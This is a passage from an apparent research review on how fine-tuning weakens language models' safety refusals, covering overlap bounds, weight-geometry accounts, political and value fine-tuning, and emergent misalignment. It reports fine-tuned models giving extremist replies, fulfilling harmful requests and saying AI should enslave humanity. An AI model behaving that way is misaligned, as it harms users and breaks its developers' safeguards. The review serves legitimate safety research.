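$$G_f(P_\theta) \;\le\; \lambda \sum_{x \,\in\, \hat D \,\cap\, D_f} \hat D(x)\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\hat\mu(x)\,|\,\mu_f(x)\right)$$

The sum covers only prompts that can occur in both datasets. $\hat D(x)$ is the probability of such a prompt in the safety data, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two datasets' target answers to it differ. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.5, shared prompts make up 10% of the safety data, and each has a divergence of 2, then the gap is at most 0.1. If the datasets share no prompts, the gap is zero.

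The proof assumes that the model can represent all the target distributions exactly, that its log-probabilities are bounded, and that training finds the best possible weights. A companion result bounds the safety gap $G_s$, the extra loss on the original safety data. This bound shrinks as $\lambda$ grows and as the developer's safety data come closer to the original data. Together, the two bounds describe a trade-off in which a larger $\lambda$ protects safety more but can reduce capability more when the datasets conflict.

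In ordinary harmless fine-tuning there are no safety data, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound on the safety gap contains a term proportional to $1/\lambda$ and then sets no limit at all. Another of the theorems does apply without safety data:

$$G_s(P_\theta) \;\le\; G_s(P_{\theta_s}) + L_s\,\epsilon$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the aligned model's weights, $\epsilon$ is the furthest training may move them, and $L_s$ is the steepest rate at which the safety loss can change within that distance. The bound limits how much the safety loss can rise, but doesn't predict that it will rise.

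Seawell and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues for the claim that fine-tuning on code weakens safety less than fine-tuning on chat, but that experiment never tested the models with harmful requests. Chen and colleagues first trained the Llama-2 7B base model on Orca, a general collection of instructions and answers. They treated Orca as the safety data and measured safety as the loss on it. They then fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, code changes or reasoning problems, with Orca mixed in. Training on code had the smallest capability gap, which fits the bound because requests to edit code rarely resemble Orca's prompts. The experiment shows that code and general chat interfere less with each other, but it leaves open whether fine-tuning on code weakens refusals less.

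Evidence from actual refusals is mixed. Llama-2's harmfulness rate was 15.4% after training on database queries and 23.4% after training on chat summaries, as the overlap account would predict. Hsiung and colleagues found only a modest effect when they directly varied the similarity between safety and task data. The high damage from mathematics in He and colleagues' experiments is evidence against that account, since arithmetic problems look nothing like requests for malware.

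Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look for overlap in the weights instead of the data. They argue that a few directions matter much more for safety than the rest. A random update to billions of weights would almost entirely miss those directions, so simple drift should do little harm. But a training run can start by missing them and then curve towards them. Early in training, its path is approximately

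$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

where $\theta_0$ are the aligned weights, $t$ is training time, $g$ is the gradient of the new task's loss at $\theta_0$, and $\nabla g$ describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. Even if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, the second term can point into them. Movement along them then grows with $t^2$. Since the safety loss grows with the square of that movement, it grows at least as fast as $t^4$.

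Springer and colleagues call the loss inevitable under these conditions, but calculating the curvature that their argument depends on required too much computation, so they tested a simpler score for how far a finished update extends into the sensitive directions. With full fine-tuning, the score was higher for openly harmful data and bad medical or financial advice than for most harmless data. It did not clearly identify 100 high-risk Alpaca examples, although training on these raised Llama 3.2 3B's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 out of 5, while random examples raised it to only 1.76. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness, and two LoRA runs on harmless data left Llama's average at 1.10.

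Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions that affect safety alone. This account could still be right, because the same direction can be important for both refusals and other skills. But their finding suggests that a developer can't avoid the sensitive directions without also limiting what the model learns.

### Which explanations are compatible

Forgetting is compatible with all the other explanations, since it requires only that the loss function allow refusals to weaken. Shallow alignment and routing also fit together well, because shallow alignment concerns the position in the reply and routing concerns the position in the network. Guo and colleagues made their internal measurements at the first token of the reply. A large early update could change how the last layers produce the opening, and the rest of the answer would follow from it.

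That combination explains sudden losses better than slow ones. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on Alpaca with LoRA, its harmfulness rate was only 2.4% after 100 examples but 44.8% after 5,000, while its MMLU score fell by about 3 points. In that run, the model seems instead to have gradually forgotten its refusals in particular.

The helpfulness and overlap accounts make different predictions, but most existing experiments change several things at once. For example, Fraser and colleagues found that training a model on its own answers did much less damage than training it on the answers in a dataset. The model's own answers keep its usual openings, which would explain the result under the shallow account. But they also produce a low loss, so training moves the weights less, which would reduce forgetting.

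A better experiment would fine-tune several copies of one aligned model, stop training each copy when its weights had moved the same distance, and test refusals every few updates. Olmo 3 would be a good choice because its developer has documented its safety datasets. For each explanation taken alone, the table shows the predicted loss of refusals relative to the loss after training on ordinary questions and answers.

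| Change to the training data | Forgetting | Helpfulness tension | Shallow alignment | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers, with the model's usual openings added | Same loss | Same loss | Much less | Same loss |
| Questions less similar to the safety data | Same loss | Same loss | Same loss | Less |
| Plain articles, with no questions or answers | Same loss | Less | Less | Less |

Opinion data would need a separate version, because a model may also infer from the answers what kind of speaker it should be.

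Routing needs a different test because it concerns what remains after refusals have weakened. Researchers could give the same 10 safety examples to a fine-tuned model that used to refuse and to a model of similar general ability that never learned to refuse. If only the first model began refusing again, that would be strong evidence that its earlier safety training had survived. If both began refusing equally well, the first model's quick recovery would be little evidence of what it had retained.

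## What fine-tuning on political opinions does beyond politics

Fine-tuning a model on one political subject usually changes its opinions on others. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 200 sober, right-leaning answers about economics gave extreme replies to 28% of open-ended questions about subjects such as immigrants and Jewish people, while the original model gave none. Partisan training has also made some models worse at logic and more likely to repeat common misconceptions. These studies did not test whether it weakens a model's refusals to help with malware or weapons.

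### How opinions spread between subjects

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, used GPT-4 to generate roughly 6,000 questions on crime and guns, economics, gender, immigration, race and science. Each question had a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on up to about 1,000 answers from one side on one subject, after removing questions that also touched on any of the other five subjects. GPT-4 then labelled the models' answers on all six subjects as left, neutral or right, which gave a score from -1 (always left) to 1 (always right).

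GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 both moved in the intended direction on most subjects, including ones absent from the training data. For example, GPT-3.5 became strongly right-leaning on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. It also moved further than Llama-2 overall, and on some subjects the shift to the right was close to the maximum of 2 points.

Small amounts of data were often enough to shift the model's views on other topics. After training on 100 left-leaning answers about gender, Llama-2's score on immigration moved left, from roughly neutral to about -0.7. A hundred right-leaning answers hardly changed its score on immigration but moved it well to the right on economics and race. Even when mixed with all 52,000 Alpaca examples, 1,000 partisan answers still shifted the model substantially. Alpaca alone moved Llama-2 somewhat to the left, so even a general instruction dataset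 can unintentionally change a model's politics.

These scores show which position a model takes when asked for one, because the test prompt required the models to state a clear political position, which could be left, right or neutral. The experiment didn't measure whether the models had become more willing to volunteer opinions, so it provides little evidence about opinion avoidance.

Preference training can also shift a model's political opinions. PoliTune, a 2024 project, applied it to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, using data based on posts from the right-leaning platform Truth Social and left-leaning Reddit communities. In *A Multi-Dimensional Audit of Politically Aligned Large Language Models*, Korver, Mostagir and Reda (2026) trained models with PoliTune's data and method and found that the models moved towards the intended political side.

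Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside four Llama and Qwen models for the cause of the spread. They used the questions written for the 2024 experiment to train a left-leaning and a right-leaning copy of each model on each subject. They then compared the activity of individual neurons, the small units inside a model's layers, as the two copies processed the same text. The score for neuron $i$ was

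$$S_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[t]-a_i^{\text{left}}[t]\right)^2}$$

where $a_i[t]$ is the neuron's activity at token $t$ and $T$ is the total number of tokens in the answers. A high score means that the neuron behaves very differently in the two copies. The researchers called a neuron general if it scored highly for all six subjects, and topic-specific if it scored highly for at least one subject but not for all six. About 4.35% of neurons were general and about 0.65% were topic-specific.

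When the researchers copied the activity of the general neurons from a right-leaning model into the original, its answers moved to the right on every topic. Copying the topic-specific neurons mainly affected answers on that topic. This fits the idea that political opinions share some internal mechanisms, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the selected neurons were in the top layers, close to the output, so copying them may have transferred much of the fine-tuned model's answer. Nearly the same neurons also scored highly for every topic, and some of them might respond to any change in how a model argues or writes. Comparing two copies trained on contrasting non-political answers would help to check this.

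Zhang, Yang and colleagues propose a remedy, InhibitFT, which freezes the general neurons during fine-tuning. They measured how far opinions on other subjects moved using a spread score. In Llama 3.1 8B, training on right-leaning answers about crime produced a score of 0.847. Freezing the general neurons lowered it to 0.433, while freezing the same number of random neurons left it at 0.907. For training on science, freezing the general neurons lowered the score only from 0.547 to 0.505.

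The paper reports an average improvement of 20.6% for this model. That figure appears to be the average fall in the score, about 0.21 points, which is a relative reduction of about a third. Either way, most of the spread remained. The researchers checked that the models' answers stayed grammatical and relevant but did not check refusals.

### From measured answers to extreme opinions

The 2024 experiments used openly political questions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, asked whether data that looks harmless to a developer could have similar effects. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, with four training passes over each dataset. The datasets contained 50 to 200 examples, all of which passed moderation.

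The main datasets contained answers to the same 200 economics questions, written in dry academic prose from a right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced perspective. On the best way to raise taxes, for example, the right-leaning answer favoured taxing consumption at low rates, and the left-leaning one favoured progressive taxes on income and wealth. Other datasets were closer to ordinary commercial work, including one with 62 questions on business and finance and another with 50 pieces of workplace advice in the style of a human resources (HR) consultant who stresses systemic causes of inequality. The music datasets expressed a taste for country music or for pop, indie and hip-hop. The food-safety datasets contained accurate advice in a scientific tone, the same advice in the tone of a wellness magazine, or pseudoscience, which was the only openly false material.

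Graham and colleagues use the term ideological generalisation for the spread of opinions from such data to unrelated subjects. They measured it with a judge that scored answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left) on ten subjects, including criminal justice, health and cultural taste. Right-leaning economics data moved the average 0.19 to the right, and left-leaning data moved it 0.17 to the left. The business data had about three-quarters of the effect of the economics data. The HR advice moved the model 0.15 to the left, although it was meant to be useful to a personnel department.

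The judge was a language model, so the researchers also compared the fine-tuned models' answers to 1,506 survey questions with those of American adults. The original model was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047 on the survey's scale. Right-leaning economics training reduced the gap to 0.008, and left-leaning training widened it to 0.072. These changes are smaller than those the judge found but consistent with them. The training had not simply damaged the models, since their answers to questions about hobbies and practical skills showed almost no political shift, and every model except the one trained on pseudoscience stayed within 1 point of the original's 94.6% on grade-school mathematics.

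To look for extreme opinions, the researchers wrote 85 prompts on far-right themes such as race science and 85 on far-left themes such as revolutionary violence. A judge scored each reply from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme). They also asked eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. Another 40 prompts came from users with dangerous delusions or plans, such as stopping insulin or chemotherapy. Scores for these replies range from 0 (the model fully agreed with the user) to 1 (it fully pushed back).

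| Training data | Far-right prompts | Far-left prompts | Extreme replies to open questions | Pushback against delusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% | 0.82 |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% | 0.82 |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% | 0.74 |
| Business and finance, right-leaning | 0.39 | 0.20 | 8% | 0.51 |
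| Business and finance, balanced | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0% | 0.67 |
| HR advice | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.78 |
| Music, right-leaning | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% | 0.69 |
| Music, left-leaning | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% | 0.81 |
| Food safety, accurate and scientific | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0% | 0.82 |
| Food safety, accurate with a pseudoscientific tone | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0% | 0.58 |
| Food safety, pseudoscience | 0.63 | 0.60 | 69% | 0.10 |

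Training on balanced economics answers, the most useful control, raised the score on far-right prompts to 0.28, as much as training on right-leaning answers did. Right-leaning training also produced a slightly higher score on far-left prompts than on far-right ones. Both results are hard to explain if the model only adopted the politics of its training data.

The prompts help explain this, because many of them push for an extreme reply, for example by treating a bigoted claim as shared knowledge or asking for an essay defending it. A higher score can therefore mean that the model had become more compliant, which any fine-tuning might cause. Balanced economics data may have weakened the model's resistance much as the harmless datasets did in earlier experiments.

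The open questions give clearer evidence that the opinions themselves matter, because nothing in them encourages an extreme reply. The balanced model gave no extreme replies in 160 attempts, while the right-leaning one gave them 28% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 48%. The interval is wide because the rate varied so much between questions. It was 70% for the question about Jewish people and zero for the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership.

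The left-leaning model gave almost no extreme replies, but the questions are more likely to reveal far-right opinions than far-left ones. They concern ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership. Questions about landlords or billionaires might have given a different result.

Tone mattered as well as content. When the researchers rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style, without changing the arguments, the rate of extreme replies to open questions fell from 28% to 2%. Tone also explains most of the difference between the two accurate food-safety datasets. The model's score for pushing back against delusions rose from 0.74 to 0.82 after training on the dataset with a scientific tone, but fell to 0.58 after training on the one with a pseudoscientific tone. When a user blamed a phone mast for intrusive thoughts,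 the original model corrected the mistake, while the model trained on the pseudoscientific tone sympathized.

Fine-tuning on partisan economics data did not weaken pushback. The left-leaning and right-leaning models both scored 0.82, higher than the original model. The right-leaning business data lowered the score to 0.51, but the balanced business data also lowered it, to 0.67, so some of the drop probably came from the business material itself rather than its political slant. With only 40 prompts, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance.

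The effect was weaker in Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model trained with LoRA. Right-leaning economics data moved its average score 0.04 to the right, and left-leaning data moved it 0.09 to the left. Balanced data moved it 0.06 to the right, more than the right-leaning data did, so these scores do not show that right-leaning opinions had an effect of their own. The models differed more clearly when forced to choose between two options. The original chose the left-leaning option 38.6% of the time, compared with 32.1% after balanced training and 20.7% after right-leaning training. Longer training increased the shifts, so part of the difference between Gemma-3 and GPT-4.1 may come from the training settings.

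As a remedy, Graham and colleagues tried mixing the 200 economics answers with 200 generic ones about programming, productivity and everyday tasks. This roughly halved the average shift from left-leaning data, to 0.10, but all ten subjects still changed significantly. It worked better for right-leaning data, where the average shift was 0.02 and two subjects still changed significantly. The researchers suggest that the right-leaning data lost more of its effect because it had to overcome GPT-4.1's existing left lean.

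Mixing in generic data also reduced extreme replies to the far-right prompts. When the researchers repeated that test, the original model scored 0.14, the right-leaning model 0.40 and the right-leaning model trained with generic data 0.22. They did not repeat the far-left prompts, so the experiment cannot show whether generic data makes left-leaning models less extreme.

### Showing examples in the prompt

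A developer can also use few-shot prompting, which influences a model through examples in its prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five of the economics answers and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all subjects. They repeated this with five different sets of examples.

On new economics questions, the prompted model moved almost as far as the fine-tuned one. Right-leaning examples shifted it by 0.21, compared with 0.26 for fine-tuning, and left-leaning examples shifted it by 0.17, compared with 0.24. On the ten other subjects, right-leaning examples moved the prompted model by an average of only 0.01, compared with about 0.21 for fine-tuning. Left-leaning examples moved it by 0.15, compared with about 0.21.

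The researchers recommend few-shot prompting as a way to predict, with little compute, which direction fine-tuning will move a model. It worked well for the left-leaning economics data but poorly for the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, prompting with the right-leaning examples moved the model 0.07 to the left, while fine-tuning on that data moved it 0.28 to the right. A developer who relied on prompting would have wrongly expected little change outside economics.

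The comparison is also uneven because the prompted model had five examples, while the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples four times over. Some of the extra effect may therefore come from the larger amount of data rather than from changing the weights. Putting all 200 examples in the prompt would be a fairer test.

### Inferred identities and emergent misalignment

Graham and colleagues propose that a model infers from the training answers what kind of person would write them, and then replies as that person on other subjects. A developer who wants an assistant with particular views on tax might get one that imitates a whole character, including opinions that were not in the training data.

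Several of their observations fit the identity account. The right-leaning economics model, whose training answers sounded academic, accepted racial pseudoscience presented in academic language but resisted conspiracy theories. The model trained on food pseudoscience agreed with almost any claim that challenged the mainstream, from the left or the right. A model trained to answer like a snobbish lover of classical music moved to the right on personal relationships and to the left on the environment, which a character explains more easily than a general shift to one side. The identity account also explains why using ChatGPT's usual tone reduced the effect, since those answers still sounded like the original assistant.

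But these observations come mainly from reading replies, and the researchers leave tests of the model's internal state to future work. One of their results suggests that at least part of the spread beyond politics comes from a simpler process, association between words, which doesn't require a coherent character. The right-leaning economics model chose the physical direction "right" over "left" 49% of the time, compared with 44.5% for the original model and 36.1% for the left-leaning one. Free-market views give no reason to prefer a physical direction.

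The best-known case of such broad effects involves harmful training data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese-language summary of the paper, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, while the original model gave no misaligned answers. Some of the fine-tuned model's replies said that AI should enslave humanity.

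In an earlier version of the work, *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code no longer caused the broader misbehaviour when the examples gave a good reason for writing it, such as a class on computer security. This supports the idea that a model learns something about the character of whoever would write an answer, since hiding a flaw from a customer may suggest malice in a way that writing the same code for a class does not.

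Experiments on emergent misalignment are a useful comparison but not an exact match, because Graham and colleagues' data was mostly accurate or defensible. But harmful data may not be essential to emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some.

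The same paper reports a result from Soligo and colleagues (2026) that may explain why the effects are so broad. They found that a model can reach a generally misaligned solution much more easily than a narrowly misaligned one, as measured by efficiency and stability. This may be because the general rule is simpler. A model trained on bad financial advice, for example, could learn "give bad advice" or "give bad advice about finance and good advice about everything else". If every training example is about finance, both rules fit the data equally well, so the training loss does not reward the extra condition.

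Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to avoid this by training Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. They hoped to find a run that learned the advice just as well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no convincing example, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as they tested more questions. This is consistent with the broad solution being easier, but they used only LoRA and varied only the schedule, so other methods might still produce a narrow change.

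A model can fit right-leaning answers about economics equally well by leaning right on everything or only on economics. Chen, He and colleagues filtered their training questions to isolate one subject, so the loss did not penalize a wider change. Adding answers that keep the model's original position on other subjects should discourage that change. Graham and colleagues used generic data with no political content, which could discourage it only indirectly.

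These patterns may not be deep properties of models. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), models misaligned by narrow fine-tuning seemed to recover after training on only a few good examples, but the recovery depended largely on differences in answer length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The large effect of tone on the economics models suggests a similar sensitivity to surface features.

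### Partisan structure that survives alignment training

A broad shift is easier to explain if the original model already contains organized partisan views but keeps them out of its answers. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, found evidence of this by comparing the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the aligned model's internal representations that separates Republican text from Democratic text. She then gave the base and aligned models 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Medicare for All would", and measured where each model's representations fell along that direction. The aligned model's scores spanned a range of about 0.40, compared with about 1.75 for the base model. The aligned model's text was also less partisan. For example, it completed the Medicare sentence with a neutral description, while the base model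 attacked the policy.

Tam also identified five features inside the model that correspond to recognizable political messages, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy. Some were active in the base model, but all five stayed at zero in the aligned model on all 84 prompts. When she artificially increased two of them, the base model wrote more partisan text. The aligned model's internal partisan score moved as much, but its text stayed balanced.

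Tam concludes that alignment training disconnects partisan structure from the output without removing it. In her earlier work, pushing the aligned model's representations strongly along the whole partisan direction made it write partisan text, so the structure can still affect the output. If she is right, ideological fine-tuning might only have to reconnect the output to opinions that the model already links, rather than teach it each opinion separately. That would explain why fine-tuning on 100 answers about gender can change a model's views on economics.

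This closely resembles the routing account of refusals, in which a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests but no longer refuses them. The resemblance does not mean that one change would cause the other. Tam compared two released versions of one model without fine-tuning either, and her tests included no harmful requests. She also derived the partisan direction from the aligned model, so scores along it may not measure partisanship as well in the base model.

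### Bias and accuracy in partisan models

Developers who want a partisan model, for example to draft campaign material, can fine-tune one or tell an ordinary model to act partisan. Korver and colleagues compared the two approaches. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with PoliTune's data and method, and gave these and five other models a system prompt telling them to act as a left-wing or right-wing person.

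To measure bias, the researchers wrote 40 short profiles of invented Americans, each in two versions, one calling the person liberal and the other conservative. Each model continued both versions, and the researchers compared how positive the two continuations were. A difference of 0 means equal treatment, and the largest possible difference is 10.

| Model | Left-wing, fine-tuned | Left-wing, role-played | Right-wing, fine-tuned | Right-wing, role-played |
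|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.50 | 1.62 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.25 | 3.25 | 0.50 | 2.50 |

Every difference favoured the model's own side, but the fine-tuned models were less biased than those told to play a partisan in all four comparisons. They were also generally less angry and toxic about opposing politicians, most clearly in the case of left-wing Llama. Models told to play a partisan may exaggerate the part more than models trained on preferences between political posts. This advantage is tentative because the comparisons included only two fine-tuned models.

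Fine-tuning generally reduced accuracy more than role-play did, especially when the models leaned right. Korver and colleagues asked the models 259 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and checked whether each reply was closer to an acceptable answer or to a false one. The left-leaning fine-tuned models, however, did better on politically sensitive questions. The researchers describe the lost accuracy as increased hallucination, but the test more specifically measures how often a model repeats popular errors.

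Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice logic questions also fell, from 61.1% to 51.2%, after left-wing training, but barely changed after right-wing training. Mistral's fell from 50.6% to 45.0% after left-wing training and to 26.6% after right-wing training. That last score is close to what guessing would produce, so general damage to the model's abilities could account for many of the right-wing Mistral model's false answers. The training data came from social media and nobody had checked it for accuracy, which makes it hard to attribute these effects to the political opinions themselves.

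Korver and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have interfered with the original models' safeguards, but their tests cannot confirm this. A wrong answer about where Barack Obama was born shows a loss of accuracy, and a model can make that mistake while still refusing to write malware.

### The missing test of hazard refusals

None of these studies measured how often a politically fine-tuned model fulfills hazardous requests. Chen, He and colleagues measured political opinions, as did Zhang, Yang and colleagues. Graham and colleagues measured opinions, extremity and pushback, and Korver and colleagues measured partisanship, bias, accuracy and persuasiveness.

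Graham and colleagues' prompts come closest to testing refusals, but most of them measure something else. The opinions a model volunteers, whether racist or moderate, don't reliably show whether it would refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The delusion prompts involve serious danger, mostly to the user, but they test whether a model corrects a false belief rather than whether it declines to help someone cause harm. Only the prompts that ask for extremist essays resemble ordinary refusal tests, and the published score combines them with the others.

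*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which studies emergent misalignment, also treats lost refusals as related to broad misbehaviour but distinct from it. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour and reports refusal, capability and coherence separately. It pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one, and a test of partisan data would need similar matched controls.

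The indirect evidence on whether political fine-tuning weakens hazard refusals is mixed. Political datasets are often small and full of direct answers to questions that some models avoid, and training on previously avoided questions can weaken other refusals. Balanced economics data made GPT-4.1 more compliant with extremist prompts, which suggests that something other than politics weakened its resistance. But left-leaning and right-leaning economics data made the model push back more against dangerous delusions. If models do adopt the identity behind their training answers, a model that takes on the identity of an academic economist with strong views on tax has no obvious reason to help with ransomware.

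OpenAI normally blocks a fine-tuned model that fails too many of its safety tests, and Graham and colleagues were able to use all of their models. If OpenAI ran its usual tests, it is unlikely that any of these models had lost its hazard refusals completely. This is only slight reassurance, because OpenAI also did not block the models that volunteered racist opinions.

The economics datasets would suit a direct test because their right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers all respond to the same 200 questions, so the balanced answers can serve as a neutral control. A researcher could train several copies of Gemma-3 on each version and send them all the same hazardous requests. If the copies trained on partisan answers refused fewer requests than those trained on balanced answers, that would be evidence that changing a model's politics can itself weaken its refusals.

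## What fine-tuning on human values and character traits does to refusals

Two studies of value fine-tuning seem to conflict. *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to express particular human values made it more toxic. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) found that models refused more harmful requests after training on values such as empathy and honesty. The studies used different starting models, data and tests, and neither isolates how new values affect an aligned model's refusals. Experiments at Anthropic suggest that value training can make a model behave more safely, but later training may gradually weaken the new values.

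### Llama-2 with 154 sets of values

Choi and colleagues based their experiment on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which describes people by how important they consider ten basic values, sorted into four groups. Openness to change covers self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (excitement and challenge) and hedonism (pleasure for oneself). Self-enhancement covers achievement (success by society's standards) and power (status and control over people and resources). Conservation covers security (safety and stability), conformity (not upsetting others or breaking social norms) and tradition (respect for cultural and religious customs). Self-transcendence covers benevolence (the welfare of people close to oneself) and universalism (tolerance and protection for all people and for nature).

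A profile rates each value from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers used 154 profiles. Fourteen were artificial extremes, with a 6 for one value, or for all the values in one of the four groups, and a 1 for everything else. For the other 140, they took the ten European Social Survey respondents whose profiles were most similar to each extreme.

They trained a separate copy of Llama-2 7B on each profile, using LoRA. They first trained each copy to write arguments about social issues that fitted its profile, then to predict how far it should agree with statements about values. The arguments came from a public collection of about 8,000, labeled with the values behind them. The training worked reasonably well, with an average error of 0.076 on a standard values questionnaire, compared with 0.108 when the researchers only described the profile in the prompt.

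The main safety test used 3,000 unfinished sentences that tend to lead to toxic text. Each model continued every sentence ten times, and Perspective API scored the continuations for toxicity. The toxicity probability is the share of sentences for which at least one of the ten continuations scored 0.5 or more. This probability was 17.02% for the untuned model and averaged 30.93% for the value-tuned models. Toxic training data does not explain the increase, since Perspective API gave only 5 of the 8,000 training arguments a score above 0.5 and none a score above 0.7.

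Value-tuned models also wrote negative text about disfavored social groups more often, with the rate rising from 7.59% to 18.49%. But training on chat summaries raised it further, to 22.44%, so an increase this large does not require value data. The increase may also depend on model size. In a smaller follow-up with 56 profiles, value tuning raised the rate from 6.82% to 19.58% in Gemma-3 1B, but only from 16.77% to 17.98% in Gemma-3 27B.

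### Links between particular values and harms

Choi and colleagues then sent the 154 models Qi's 330 harmful requests and another 700 from BeaverTails. They used linear regression to estimate how the share of harmful replies in each category changed with the weight a profile gave to each value. These are the main links they describe:

| Value given more weight | More harmful replies | Fewer harmful replies |
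|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, child abuse, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Abuse, deception, physical violence, terrorism, privacy violations |
| Stimulation | Discrimination | Illegal activity |
| Self-direction | Sexual content | |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
| Conformity | Political campaigning | |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
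| Security | | Tailored financial advice |

The researchers argue that a value-tuned model behaves like a person with the same values. Some links fit that idea, since psychologists have found that people who value hedonism are more likely to reject legal norms. Others fit less well. For example, studies of people associate valuing power with interpersonal violence, but models trained to value power gave fewer harmful replies about physical violence.

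The researchers attribute this exception to the training data, in which the conclusion of arguments based on power is often that society must prevent violence. They trace the link between stimulation and fewer replies about illegal activity to a debate about police entrapment, in which both sides condemned crime. If they are right, the models learned specific opinions from the arguments as well as general values, and a different collection of arguments might produce different links.

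Some of the links in the table may also be due to chance. Ten values and 25 harm categories give 250 possible links, and about a dozen would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance even if values had no effect. The link between universalism and deception is a good candidate for a chance result, because the researchers have no ready explanation for it.

### Whether the models had refusals to lose

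Choi and colleagues started from what they call "vanilla" Llama-2 7B, which was almost certainly the base model. It gave replies with the highest harmfulness score to 65% of Qi's requests about adult content, while the aligned version, Llama-2-7b-Chat, fulfilled fewer than 1% of Qi's 330 requests before fine-tuning. A model that already fulfils most harmful requests rarely refuses, so this experiment can't show whether value tuning weakens refusals.

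Results on the harmful requests also differ from those on the toxicity test. The table compares the models on the three categories in Qi's set that had the strongest positive links to a value. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the percentages are the share of replies that scored 5. Each value-tuned figure covers the 11 models whose profiles put the most weight on that value, so value tuning should have done the most harm in these cases.

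| Category | Value | Untuned model | Value-tuned models | Value-tuned models told to disregard the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content | Self-direction | 4.31 (65%) | 4.10 (56%) | 2.45 (13%) |
| Deception | Universalism | 3.51 (40%) | 3.43 (41%) | 2.69 (25%) |
| Political campaigning | Universalism | 3.94 (51%) | 3.50 (32%) | 2.65 (15%) |

The value-tuned models had slightly lower average scores than the untuned model in all three categories. The claim that value tuning makes a model more harmful therefore depends mainly on the toxicity and bias tests, in which the model continues a sentence and has nothing to refuse.

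Training that weakens refusals may also make a model's text less toxic. In Choi and colleagues' tests, training on Alpaca lowered the toxicity probability to 4.89%, and training on Dolly lowered it to 5.92%. Qi and colleagues found that training on the same two datasets weakened the refusals of Llama-2-7b-Chat. The two studies started from different models, but their results are a good reason not to treat a toxicity score as a measure of refusal.

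The format of the training data may explain part of the harm that Choi and colleagues found. The models had learned to write reasons for a position. The paper prints ten replies from value-tuned models to harmful prompts, and seven begin with "Because". When a user asks why some ethnic group has a bad trait, a reply that starts this way accepts the insult as true. A model trained on the same arguments without a value profile would be a useful control. The nearest comparison is the untuned model with a profile in its prompt, which had a toxicity probability of 17.71%, hardly above the original 17.02%, so either the values themselves did little or the prompt conveyed them too weakly.

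The last column of the table shows the results of a proposed remedy. Choi and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard the value linked to the harm. For adult content, this lowered the value-tuned models' average score from 4.10 to 2.45, while a prompt asking for safe answers lowered it to 2.87. The researchers see this as further evidence that the values caused the harm. But the added sentence might also work as a general warning, since it lowered the untuned model's score too, from 4.31 to 3.96. Telling the models to disregard an unrelated value would help separate these explanations.

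Repeating the experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat would reveal more about refusals. The shallow account of alignment predicts that training a model to begin with "Because" would weaken its refusals whatever values the arguments expressed, so refusals should fall by similar amounts in all 154 copies. If the values matter, refusals should fall more in copies trained to favor hedonism than in those trained to favor security.

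### Fifteen values taken from preference data

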